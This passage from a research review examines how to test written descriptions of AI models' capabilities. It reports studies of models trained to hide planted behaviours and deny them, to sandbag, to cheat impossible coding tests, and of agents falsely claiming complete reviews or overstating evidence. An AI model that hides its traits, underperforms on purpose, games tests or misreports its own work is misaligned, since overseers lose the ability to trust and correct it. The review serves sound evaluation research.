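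The simulated weaknesses are more extreme than many real ones. Even the mildest setting, d = 0.5, halves accuracy, whereas GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trigonometric geometry was about two-thirds of its accuracy on counting. Smaller drops in accuracy would be harder to find.

The simulation also leaves out the case where the model has no weaknesses, which would be easy to add by setting d to 1. Every question would then have a 70% chance of a right answer, and every claimed weakness would be a false alarm. EvalTree can return an empty profile, but TextDiff, as set up here, always requests 20 weaknesses.

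### AuditBench and traits trained into real models

A simulated model is only a list of marks, so researchers can't use it to test a writer model that reads answers, as PRESS does. They need real models with known traits to test that kind of writer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

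They planted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by rewarding denials alone or by also penalizing confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models. A test on 50 scenarios per model confirmed that all of them showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. Without this test, a failure to find a trait could mean that the training hadn't worked.

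An investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each of the 56 models and then lists ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a language-model grader decides that at least one guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model writes many varied fragments of plain text, and the tested model continues them outside the usual chat format. Another tool, which provided summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program, lowered success to 30.9%, partly because investigators who read the summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own.

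In some failures, investigators had the evidence they needed but described it wrongly in their guess. For example, one model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A writer model could similarly read the right answers and name the wrong weakness.

Most of these traits are behaviors rather than abilities. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 28 models that are a closer match for report cards. Each was trained to answer questions from one category of MMLU wrongly unless the prompt contains a password, and to answer the other categories normally. If the prompts don't contain the password, an accurate card should name that category and no other as the one the model gets wrong. No one seems to have tested report cards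 on these models yet.

### How closely a guess has to match

Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each model describe its own behaviour. Attaching the adapter to a new model should make that model do the same.

They graded these descriptions charitably, counting one as correct if it named the right category of behaviour, even when details were missing or different. For example, if the true behaviour is withholding information when users might harm animals, a model gets full credit for saying it will open every sentence by acknowledging animal welfare. If the true behaviour is giving overlong answers, "issues with response length" is correct, although it leaves open whether the answers are too long or too short. "I sometimes communicate poorly" is too general to count.

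AuditBench requires a closer match, as the enthusiastic model shows, but it allows ten guesses and ignores the wrong ones. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without asking any questions. The investigator does much worse than that, so it evidently doesn't have the list, but the calculation shows that a success rate means little without a count of wrong guesses.

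The success rate depends heavily on the grading method. Shenoy and colleagues measured 59% when they gave the adapter to AuditBench's investigator and used AuditBench's own grading. When they looked at the adapter's descriptions directly, they found at least one correct description of the behaviour for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%. The second figure is higher partly because one correct description among many is enough.

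The 59% also seems to predate a correction to AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues found that faulty training data had taught some of their models to write the user's next message as well as their own reply. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Shenoy and colleagues put the best rival tool at 53%, but its corrected figure is 58.0%, so most of the adapter's lead may have disappeared.

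Charitable grading makes sense for an alarm that prompts someone to investigate further, but it would be a poor way to check a report card, because readers mainly need to know whether the model is strong or weak at each sub-topic. A grader that accepts "something unusual about optics" as a match for "weak at optics" might also accept much of a shuffled card, in which the verdicts are attached to the wrong sub-topics.

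### Counting false alarms

A method that reports flattery in every model will correctly identify all the models that flatter. Testing it on models that don't flatter is the only way to show that its reports are worthless.

Shenoy and colleagues found this problem with two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' responses claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models, which have other planted behaviours but don't sandbag. The claim was about twice as common among the real sandbaggers, but if one model in ten sandbagged, a single response that made it would be right only about 19% of the time. Even the real sandbaggers' responses mostly gave the wrong details, such as a password and a category of questions that came from the adapter's training examples.

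Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter has a high false-alarm rate in general. When applied to models without the behaviours from its training, it tends to report behaviours of the kind it was trained on anyway. They also had no ordinary models to use as controls in the sandbagging test, so the 15.8% comes entirely from models that had some other behaviour for the adapter to report. The rate for an ordinary model could be higher or lower.

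The rate of false alarms also varies by trait. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested a model with no planted trait. They found false confessions in at most 1.5% of answers for 12 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, but in 16.5% for the two that resemble things models often make up about themselves.

A fair test would mix models with and without planted traits and hide from the investigator which is which. An easier check, which needs no new models, is for the grader to compare the guesses about each AuditBench model with the 13 behaviours that the model doesn't have. If the investigator guesses "flattery" for half of the models that don't flatter, the same guess about the one that does is weak evidence that the investigator detected the trait. This check doesn't fully replace testing ordinary models, because any extra training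 may make a model seem odd, but it would at least show which guesses are too common to count as evidence.

### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

A planted trait usually has a clear boundary and a one-sentence description, because someone wrote the description first and trained the model to fit it. Natural weaknesses often lack a clear boundary and are hard to describe briefly. For example, a model may be somewhat worse at problems that combine several skills, in a way that no short phrase describes well.

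Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted traits may also be easier to find than traits that emerged gradually, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal workings. Their results depended heavily on the training method. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then on denials alone, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then penalized for confessing.

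The ranking of the tools also changed between groups. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A method that works best on one kind of planted trait may therefore have no advantage on another, let alone on a natural trait.

Shenoy and colleagues have more direct evidence. For two of AuditBench's behaviours, they compared the adapter's descriptions when the trait was new to the model and when it had been present throughout the adapter's training. The adapter described new traits correctly 22% and 26% of the time. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the trait had been present throughout training, which is closer to how a natural trait would be tested. These lower rates were still above the 0% without the adapter, but a test that used only newly planted traits would have overstated the adapter's performance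 by a factor of more than two.

Researchers can test capability descriptions against known weaknesses without planting any. They can measure a model's accuracy on many narrow skills, with several hundred questions for each, and treat the largest and best-established dips as the true weaknesses. The writer model then sees only 40 of the tested model's answers, all to other questions, and a checker counts the dips that the writer model reports in its card, omits or invents. The weaknesses would be real rather than planted, and the skills without a dip would serve as controls. However, small weaknesses would remain uncertain, and the test would miss weaknesses in any skill that the questions don't cover.

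## Whether a description improves predictions of behaviour

Every claim on a report card can be accurate and the card can still be no help to someone who wants to know how the model will handle the next question. The claims may cover too little, or readers may have assumed them already. Predictive gain measures this help directly. A predictor, which can be a person or a language model, forecasts the tested model's answers to the same held-out questions twice, once without the description and once with it:

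predictive gain = accuracy with the description − accuracy without it

Suppose a predictor has to say whether the tested model will get each of 100 physics questions right. It makes 70 correct forecasts without the card and 76 with it, so the gain is six percentage points. Six points mean more when there is less room for improvement, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

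normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example, the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.20, so the predictor made a fifth fewer mistakes with the card. A value of 1 would mean perfect forecasts, and a negative value would mean that the card made the forecasts worse.

### Why the run without the description is essential

A predictor can do well without knowing anything about the tested model. If the model gets 80% of questions right, a predictor that always answers "right" will be correct 80% of the time. A language model may do better by judging which questions are hard, since models tend to struggle with the same ones. An accuracy of 82% with the description could therefore reflect a large gain or none, and measuring the gain requires running the same predictor without the description.

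The gain can also be zero when the card is accurate and useful. Suppose the card correctly reports that the tested model gets 85% of questions right in nine equally large sub-topics of physics and 55% in a tenth, optics. A right answer is still the more likely outcome on every optics question, so a predictor should forecast "right" with or without the card.

Asking for probabilities solves this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a right answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. A predictor that gives the model's overall accuracy of 82% for every question scores about 0.148. One that gives 55% for optics and 85% for everything else scores about 0.140. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty about individual answers remains even when the rates are known exactly.

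Establishing a small gain takes many questions. In the example with 100 questions, 13 forecasts might have become correct with the card and seven incorrect. If the card were useless, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. With 400 questions and the same proportions, such a split would occur about 1% of the time.

A third run with a score-only card would show how much of any improvement in predictions comes from knowing the model's overall level and how much from the full card's detail.

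### From explanations to capability descriptions

The method, called counterfactual simulatability, comes from research on explanations. "Simulatability" is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, and "counterfactual" means the predictions are about altered versions of questions the model has already answered. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model checks for heart disease in two patients whose profiles differ only in age, and gives different answers. A good explanation of the first answer should mention age, so that a predictor who reads it expects the second answer to differ.

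The comparison of predictions made with and without the explanation follows a 2020 paper by Hase and colleagues. Yanda Chen and colleagues adapted the test to language models but measured accuracy only with the explanation, so their results can't show how much the explanation improved the predictions.

Their work also includes an example of why the altered question has to stay close to the original. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation gives their weights as two grams and one gram. If the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor needs to know what weight the model would give a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

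A capability description must routinely help with questions this distant. It summarizes many answers and should help with any question on its topic, while an explanation concerns one answer and only has to help with similar questions. A predictor who reads an explanation also sees the model's original answer in both runs, and often only has to decide whether a small change will flip it. A predictor with a report card has no original answer to start from. Gains from explanations therefore can't be used to estimate the gain from a report card, and none of the 2026 experiments on explanations described next included a report card.

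### Why the 2026 results on explanations differ

In January 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reported that self-explanations made judge models' predictions much more accurate but improved people's only very slightly. The researchers used seven methods to turn yes/no questions that require background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", into follow-up questions. Judge models then predicted how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B would answer the follow-ups. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points on average for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one.

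The weaker judge's gain probably overstates how much it learned from the explanations. Without them, its accuracy on one set of follow-ups was 40.5%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, and declining probably counted as a mistake. The explanations may therefore have raised the weaker judge's score partly by making it guess more often.

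For the 28 volunteers who forecast GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct forecasts out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The researchers use this comparison as an example of a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't determine the model's answer. Tests of report cards on people should record confidence as well as accuracy, because a card that makes readers surer without making them more accurate could do harm.

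In February, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported that models' explanations improved predictions of their answers for all 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The paper used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, each question describes a person by a list of features, and its partner is a real case from the same data that differs in at most two features. Five predictor models forecast the tested model's answer to the second question. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

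Even a perfect explanation couldn't have raised the normalized gain to 100%, because the tested models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the normalized gain was 35.6%, and always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced 77.8%. The same limit applies to report cards, so collecting repeated answers to each held-out question would help show how much of a predictor's error a better card could remove.

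Explanations improved predictions on average, but for 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong forecast. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

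About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. This drop is still evidence that models can add something about their own answers that other models can't.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), by the same researchers as the January study, found a larger difference between a model's own explanation and another model's. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions, each pair about the same passage. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, tried to predict the exact answers of three small models. Seeing Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning about the first question raised the judge's share of exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama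 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage or the task that helped with any model.

The form of the explanation mattered more than its source. Step-by-step reasoning produced gains of 18 to 24 points across the three models, but short justifications written after the answer produced only three to four. A fixed template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the model's answer gave the judge a gain of 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote the same kind of evidence in more fluent prose, the gain fell to about two points. Polished prose on a report card could similarly omit details that a predictor needs.

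*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found no gain in predicting behaviour from a different kind of evidence, mostly the output of tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The researchers started from real conversations and had an investigating model look for unexpected behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B read code containing randomNum(10, 2), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

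In each experiment, a predictor reads the original conversation and a claim that some edit would change the behaviour, then predicts whether the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with any of three activation-reading tools than with the conversation alone. Predictors from two other companies gave the same result. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

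Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own unexpected behaviour in prose, which is closer to the January and February experiments. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong predictors presumably started with better guesses, which the wrong claims displaced.

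These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different texts on different tasks. The February questions differ in a few listed features, so an explanation that names the decisive one is likely to help. The August behaviours were chosen because they were unexpected, and the false claims were hypotheses that an investigator had found promising enough to test. But the January and August studies both suggest that explanations help stronger predictors less. How much a report card improves predictions therefore depends on the predictor as well as the card, and a gain measured with a weak predictor may disappear, or become a loss, with a strong one.

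### How well models predict their own behaviour

The tested model is an obvious candidate to write the description, since no other model has direct access to whatever information it has about itself. The most thorough test of such self-knowledge, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026), compared 15 ways of predicting how 12 models behave. Six of the models are small or mid-sized. The other six are three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice because it was run with and without reasoning.

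Only one of the nine evaluations measures ability. The others measure conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, lies under pressure or breaks an airline's rules for a persistent customer. Each evaluation is divided into conditions, with a rate measured for each. In the ability evaluation, the conditions are the 57 subjects of MMLU and the rate is the model's accuracy on 20 questions per subject.

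Each method predicts a rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. The researchers calculated the final scores on conditions they had set aside, including 23 of the MMLU subjects.

| Basis of the prediction | Average over the evaluations | Ability (MMLU) only |
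|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's estimate for itself, after reading its own record | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| An outside model's estimate, after reading the same record | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| The model's estimate for itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
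| The model's estimate for AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The "record" is a list of the tested model's measured rates in other conditions, not a prose description. The two rows that involve a record cover eight evaluations because the ninth had no earlier results to show.

Asking a model how it would behave gave almost no information about which conditions were worse. Letting it read its own record helped, but an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted its behaviour better from the same record. That may be partly because Sonnet 4 is probably a better forecaster than some of the small models. A second comparison avoids this problem by having the same models read another model's record instead of their own. They predicted that model's behaviour about as well as their own.

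Seeing the exact questions raised the average to 0.24, but the estimates still weren't specific to the model that made them. Each model's estimates correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of themselves. Larger models didn't clearly do better. Self-reports from the leading models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible.

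This may be consistent with the February finding that models explain their own answers slightly better than outsiders do, because a model explains an answer it has just produced, and information about that answer may still be available to it. A rate across many situations doesn't appear in any single answer. However, Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction even for single behaviours. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

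### Noise ceilings and what is particular to one model

The correlations in the table can't reach 1, because chance affects the measured rates. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve on average. Suppose a model's true accuracies on MMLU subjects average 80% and have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 questions per subject, chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about nine points. The reliability, which is the share of variation in measured accuracy that comes from true differences between subjects, is then 15² / (15² + 9²), or about 0.74. The ceiling is the square root of this, about 0.86.

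Blandfort and Pawar estimate each ceiling by simulating repeated measurements and exclude cases where it falls below about 0.71. They also exclude cases with no variation to predict. For example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any test condition of one evaluation, so there was no order of conditions to predict.

The ceiling also allows them to estimate how much of the variation is particular to one model:

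model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average / noise ceiling)²

If the correlation is 0.83 and the ceiling 0.85, the share is about 0.05. The paper's own estimate is about 0.04 for the ability evaluation, compared with up to about 0.97 for the airline evaluations. Nearly the same MMLU subjects were hard for all the models, but the models varied widely in which requests led them to break the airline's rules. The poor self-reports on ability are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, since little of what a model could know about its own ability didn't also apply to the others.

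Correlation doesn't measure a model's overall level, so the figure of 0.04 doesn't mean that the models are equally good. If one model scores 20 points lower than another in every subject, their correlation is 1 and they have the same profile of relative strengths and weaknesses. The figure also depends on which models are compared and how narrow the subjects are. Twenty questions per subject are too few to reveal small differences, and MMLU subjects are broad. Narrower skills can separate models more clearly, as they did for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

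Even so, 0.83 is a demanding standard for capability descriptions. A writer model could produce a card without reading any answers, by listing the parts of physics where most models do badly. Many of the card's claims would hold on new questions, and a predictor who knew little about language models would forecast better with it. The comparison should therefore include a third card, written by a writer model for "a typical language model" without access to the tested model's answers. If the predictor in the opening example made 75 correct forecasts with this generic card, only one of the six points gained would be due to information specific to the tested model.

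Where results for other models exist, the predictor could use those instead. This baseline is much harder to beat than the constant predictor in the contrastive test, because it also reflects which questions are hard, while the constant predictor uses only each model's overall score. Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar check by measuring what each method added after accounting for other models' average behaviour. The models' estimates from the exact questions still added a little, with a remaining correlation of 0.12. For their estimates from a description, the remaining correlation was 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero.

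### The flattering shift

Models' estimates also depend on whether the question asks about themselves or about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the model could see the exact questions. On the ability evaluation, where a high rate is good, models gave themselves higher scores than they gave AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

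A correlation can't show this kind of bias, because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the estimates. Predictive gain does show it when the forecasts are probabilities, because the Brier score is worse for forecasts that are too high or too low, even when their order is right.

### Who should write the description

A description that the tested model writes from memory is therefore poor evidence about that model. It probably describes AI assistants in general more than the model itself, with a bias in the model's favour. Some of its statements could still be true, and on MMLU subjects many might be, because models are so similar there. But someone choosing between two models would learn little from comparing their self-descriptions.

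The choice of writer is less clear if the tested model first reads its own answers, as the writer model does in PRESS. Blandfort and Pawar found that this kind of evidence helps, but they found no sign that a model reads its own record better than another model's, and the outside model did better on average. An outside writer is the safer choice, provided that it is competent enough in the subject to judge the answers.

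Training a model to describe itself doesn't remove the need for an outside check. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, which improved the models' predictions on the kind of question they had trained on. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training. The gains didn't transfer broadly to other evaluations. Because skill at one kind of self-description may not transfer to another, success at reporting planted traits doesn't show that a model can describe its ordinary strengths and weaknesses.

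An outside writer can rely on general knowledge of language models wherever the 40 answers are too few to support a verdict, and readers won't be able to tell these passages from the ones based on evidence. On the ability evaluation, the outside model's forecasts reached a correlation of only 0.19, even though its record could include measured accuracies in up to 34 other MMLU subjects. Predicting performance across subjects is harder than what most report cards are needed for, since a physics card only has to predict performance on more physics questions. But the result suggests that a card on one topic will be of little use for predicting performance on another.

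### Routing as a practical test

A router sends each query to whichever of several models seems most likely to answer it well. If the router chooses by reading written profiles of the models, the quality of the answers is a test of the profiles. The right baseline is always using the model that is best overall. Profiles that convey only each model's general level can't beat this baseline, because they give the router no basis for choosing a weaker model for any particular question.

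*RouteProfile* (Xu, Pu and colleagues, May 2026) tested profiles in this way. Its router chose among eight models for each of 600 questions on mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and coding. It converted each question and each profile into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked the model whose profile was most similar to the question. The router had no training, so its choices depended only on the profiles and this measure of similarity.

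| Method of choosing a model | Average performance |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.508 |
| Plain text profile | 0.532 |
| Always the best single model | 0.547 |
| Text profile after four rounds of rewriting | 0.580 |
| The best model for each question, in hindsight | 0.679 |

The plain text profile did slightly better than choosing at random and slightly worse than always using the best single model. With 600 questions, chance can move an average by about two points, and Xu and colleagues report single runs, so neither difference is well established. To produce the rewritten profiles, a language model repeatedly summarized each model's text together with information about related models and benchmarks. After one round these profiles scored 0.526, no better than the plain text, but after four they beat the best single model by 3.3 points. That is a quarter of the gap between the best single model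 and the score from choosing with hindsight. No real router could close the whole gap, because the hindsight score also includes lucky answers.

The experiment is a weak test of capability descriptions like report cards. Its profiles came from public information, such as each model's family and published benchmark scores, rather than from the models' answers. The matching method may also have ignored much of the profiles' content. "Weak at algebra" and "strong at algebra" are both about algebra, so a router that looks for similar meaning might send an algebra question to either model.

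A better test would give a judge model the question and the report cards and have it choose which model should answer. Replacing the cards with overall scores would give a baseline, and replacing them with measured accuracies on each sub-topic would show how much is lost by using prose instead of numbers. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights*, choosing models by their measured skills raised accuracy by 3%, so even excellent cards may improve accuracy only slightly. The test would also need models of similar overall strength, because if one were clearly better, the judge could do well by always choosing it without reading the cards.

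## Checking descriptions against their sources, and how reliable the checkers are

A source check tests for source support, the least demanding of the four kinds of faithfulness. It is also the easiest way to test a report card, because the checker needs only the answers that the writer model has already read.

### How a source check works

The checker first splits the text into claims that can be true or false separately. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) divides a sentence about the image generator Stable Diffusion into three claims: that it is a latent text-to-image diffusion model, that it can produce photo-realistic images, and that it works with any text input. Someone judging the whole sentence at once could easily overlook the sweeping claim about "any" input.

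The checker then looks for answers relevant to each claim and decides whether they support it. Here are three claims from an invented example of a physics card, which a writer model wrote from 40 answers.

| Claim on the card | What the 40 answers contain | Do they support it? | Is it true of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solves circuit problems reliably" | Five circuit questions, all right, all with resistors only | Yes | No (90% right with resistors, 35% with capacitors) |
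| "Cannot solve lens problems" | Five lens questions, two right | No | No (45% right) |
| "Weaker on lenses than on other topics" | Three of five lens answers wrong, six of the other 35 wrong | Yes | Yes |

The circuit claim passes the check because the sample happened to contain only one kind of circuit. Reading the answers more carefully wouldn't expose the error, but a checker can also look at which circuits the questions covered and narrow the claim to circuits with resistors.

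The lens claim shows how summarizing can turn "failed three of five" into "cannot". The writer model's notes on one batch might record that the tested model got three of five lens problems wrong. But PRESS instructs the writer model to avoid mentioning specific problems, and later to open each merged entry with a concise overview sentence. "Got three of five wrong" could then become "struggles with lenses", and then "cannot solve lens problems", with each version looking like a fair paraphrase of the one before.

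A strict checker would reject the claim that the model "cannot" do the task, because it got two of the five answers right. A checker who looks only for supporting evidence would find the three wrong answers and approve the claim. Even "struggles" is barely supported, since two right answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 77%. Keeping the count in the text would add only a few words and let readers judge the evidence for themselves.

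### Generated model cards and the files behind them

Toma and colleagues ran a large check of model-written model cards against their sources. A model card is the documentation that developers publish with a model, covering its training data, licence, intended uses and reported test results. The researchers took 48 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed their existing cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote new cards from the remaining files and any associated papers, with a citation for each piece of information.

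A jury of models judged whether the files supported each section. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted first, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. The jury flagged nothing in 26 of the 48 cards and between one and three sections in each of the others. In total, it flagged about 31 of roughly 1,600 sections, or 2%. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited file, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were guesses that the files didn't support.

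The 2% figure is uncertain because Toma and colleagues didn't verify the flagged errors by hand. If the jury wrongly flagged one in 50 correct sections, false alarms would account for all of the flags. The jury could also have missed real errors. Some sets of files were too long for the jurors, so they saw only the files that a card cited and couldn't notice contradictions in the others.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the jury did miss errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking only had to rearrange the 48 original cards under standard headings, without adding anything. People compared the results with the originals and found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections, or 10%. Sections on intended users and ethical considerations had errors most often, in 15 of the 48 cards each. This was an older model, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but it would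 be surprising if writing a card from scratch led to only a fifth as many errors as rearranging one.

In one flagged error, the cited source supported a false claim. The generated card for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 lists 80 frequency channels for the audio input, which matches the cited paper, but the model's configuration file lists 128.

The 2% figure is probably too optimistic for report cards. Much of a model card consists of facts already written down elsewhere, but the writer of a report card has to form its own judgments from the answers. Those judgments are more like the interpretive sections where the rearranged cards went wrong most often.

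The people who checked the rearranged cards also worked in the opposite direction, listing the claims in each original card, typically 69, and looking for each one in the new version. The median card kept 93.8% of its claims, but the worst kept 47.9%. A checker could find omissions in report cards the same way, by listing the tested model's wrong answers and asking which of them a reader of the card would have expected.

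### Whether the writer read its sources

PRESS puts the tested model's answers directly into the writer model's prompt, so the writer model receives all of them. A developer may instead use an agent, a model that opens files and runs searches by itself, which can leave some files unopened.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim and whether they admit it. Twelve models carried out five review tasks, such as checking a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. The files for each task fit within every model's context window. The researchers used the agents' logs to see what they had read, and counted a file as covered if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file.

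Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their final reports were misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. Every model's reports were misleading in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

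Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Coverage improved when the researchers required six of the models to share the work with helper agents. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agent did not disclose the gap.

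An agent that says it based a report card on 40 answers may therefore have read only 25 of them. The log shows which answers it read, so a checker can catch this before checking any claims. How often this would happen with report cards is unknown. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to require thorough reading across many files, whereas an agent might well read all of 40 short answers in one file. They also studied what agents did and how they reported it, not whether a writer model can judge another model's ability.

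### Claims that go further than the evidence

A writer model may state its conclusions too strongly even if it has read everything. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) called this "smoothing" and measured it in research reports that seven systems wrote on questions from four benchmarks. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

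A score of 3 or more meant that the report materially overstated the evidence. Such scores went to at least about 22% of every system's conclusions on every benchmark, and to 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. One report stated that models built on self-attention need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The evidence showed an advantage only in particular comparisons, and suggested that such models can overfit more when data is scarce. The claim about circuits also wrongly extends a result beyond the cases it came from.

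Another common pattern was to combine separate findings into an untested conclusion. An example would be a report card with a prediction that the model will fail at calculus, based only on its mistakes in algebra and trigonometry.

To check some of these scores, two human annotators independently scored 73 conclusions. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge model agreed with one of them about as often, matching exactly 56% of the time and within one point 93% of the time. However, that annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or higher. The true rates of overstatement may therefore be lower than the reported ones, unless the judge missed about as many cases as it wrongly flagged.

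The rates probably don't apply to report cards, because writing a research report involves reconciling documents that disagree, while a marked exam answer is either right or wrong. But the tendency to overgeneralize seems to extend beyond research reports. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that model-written summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralize.

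The most useful result for anyone writing report cards comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who tested ways to reduce the problem. On one benchmark, they gave two systems the full text of the documents the systems had cited, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions that materially overstate the evidence | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
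| With the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

PRESS already gives the writer model the full answers, but its request for judgmental phrasing conflicts with these instructions. It would be easy to ask the writer model to match the strength of each claim to the number of answers supporting it, though no one seems to have tested this on report cards.

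### What the volunteers could see

Yang and colleagues report average human scores above 4 out of 5, based on 230 ratings from 18 volunteers. These scores don't confirm that the cards are accurate, because the volunteers couldn't have checked that. Each screen showed them one question, the tested model's answer, and a card excerpt that a language model had chosen to fit that question and answer.

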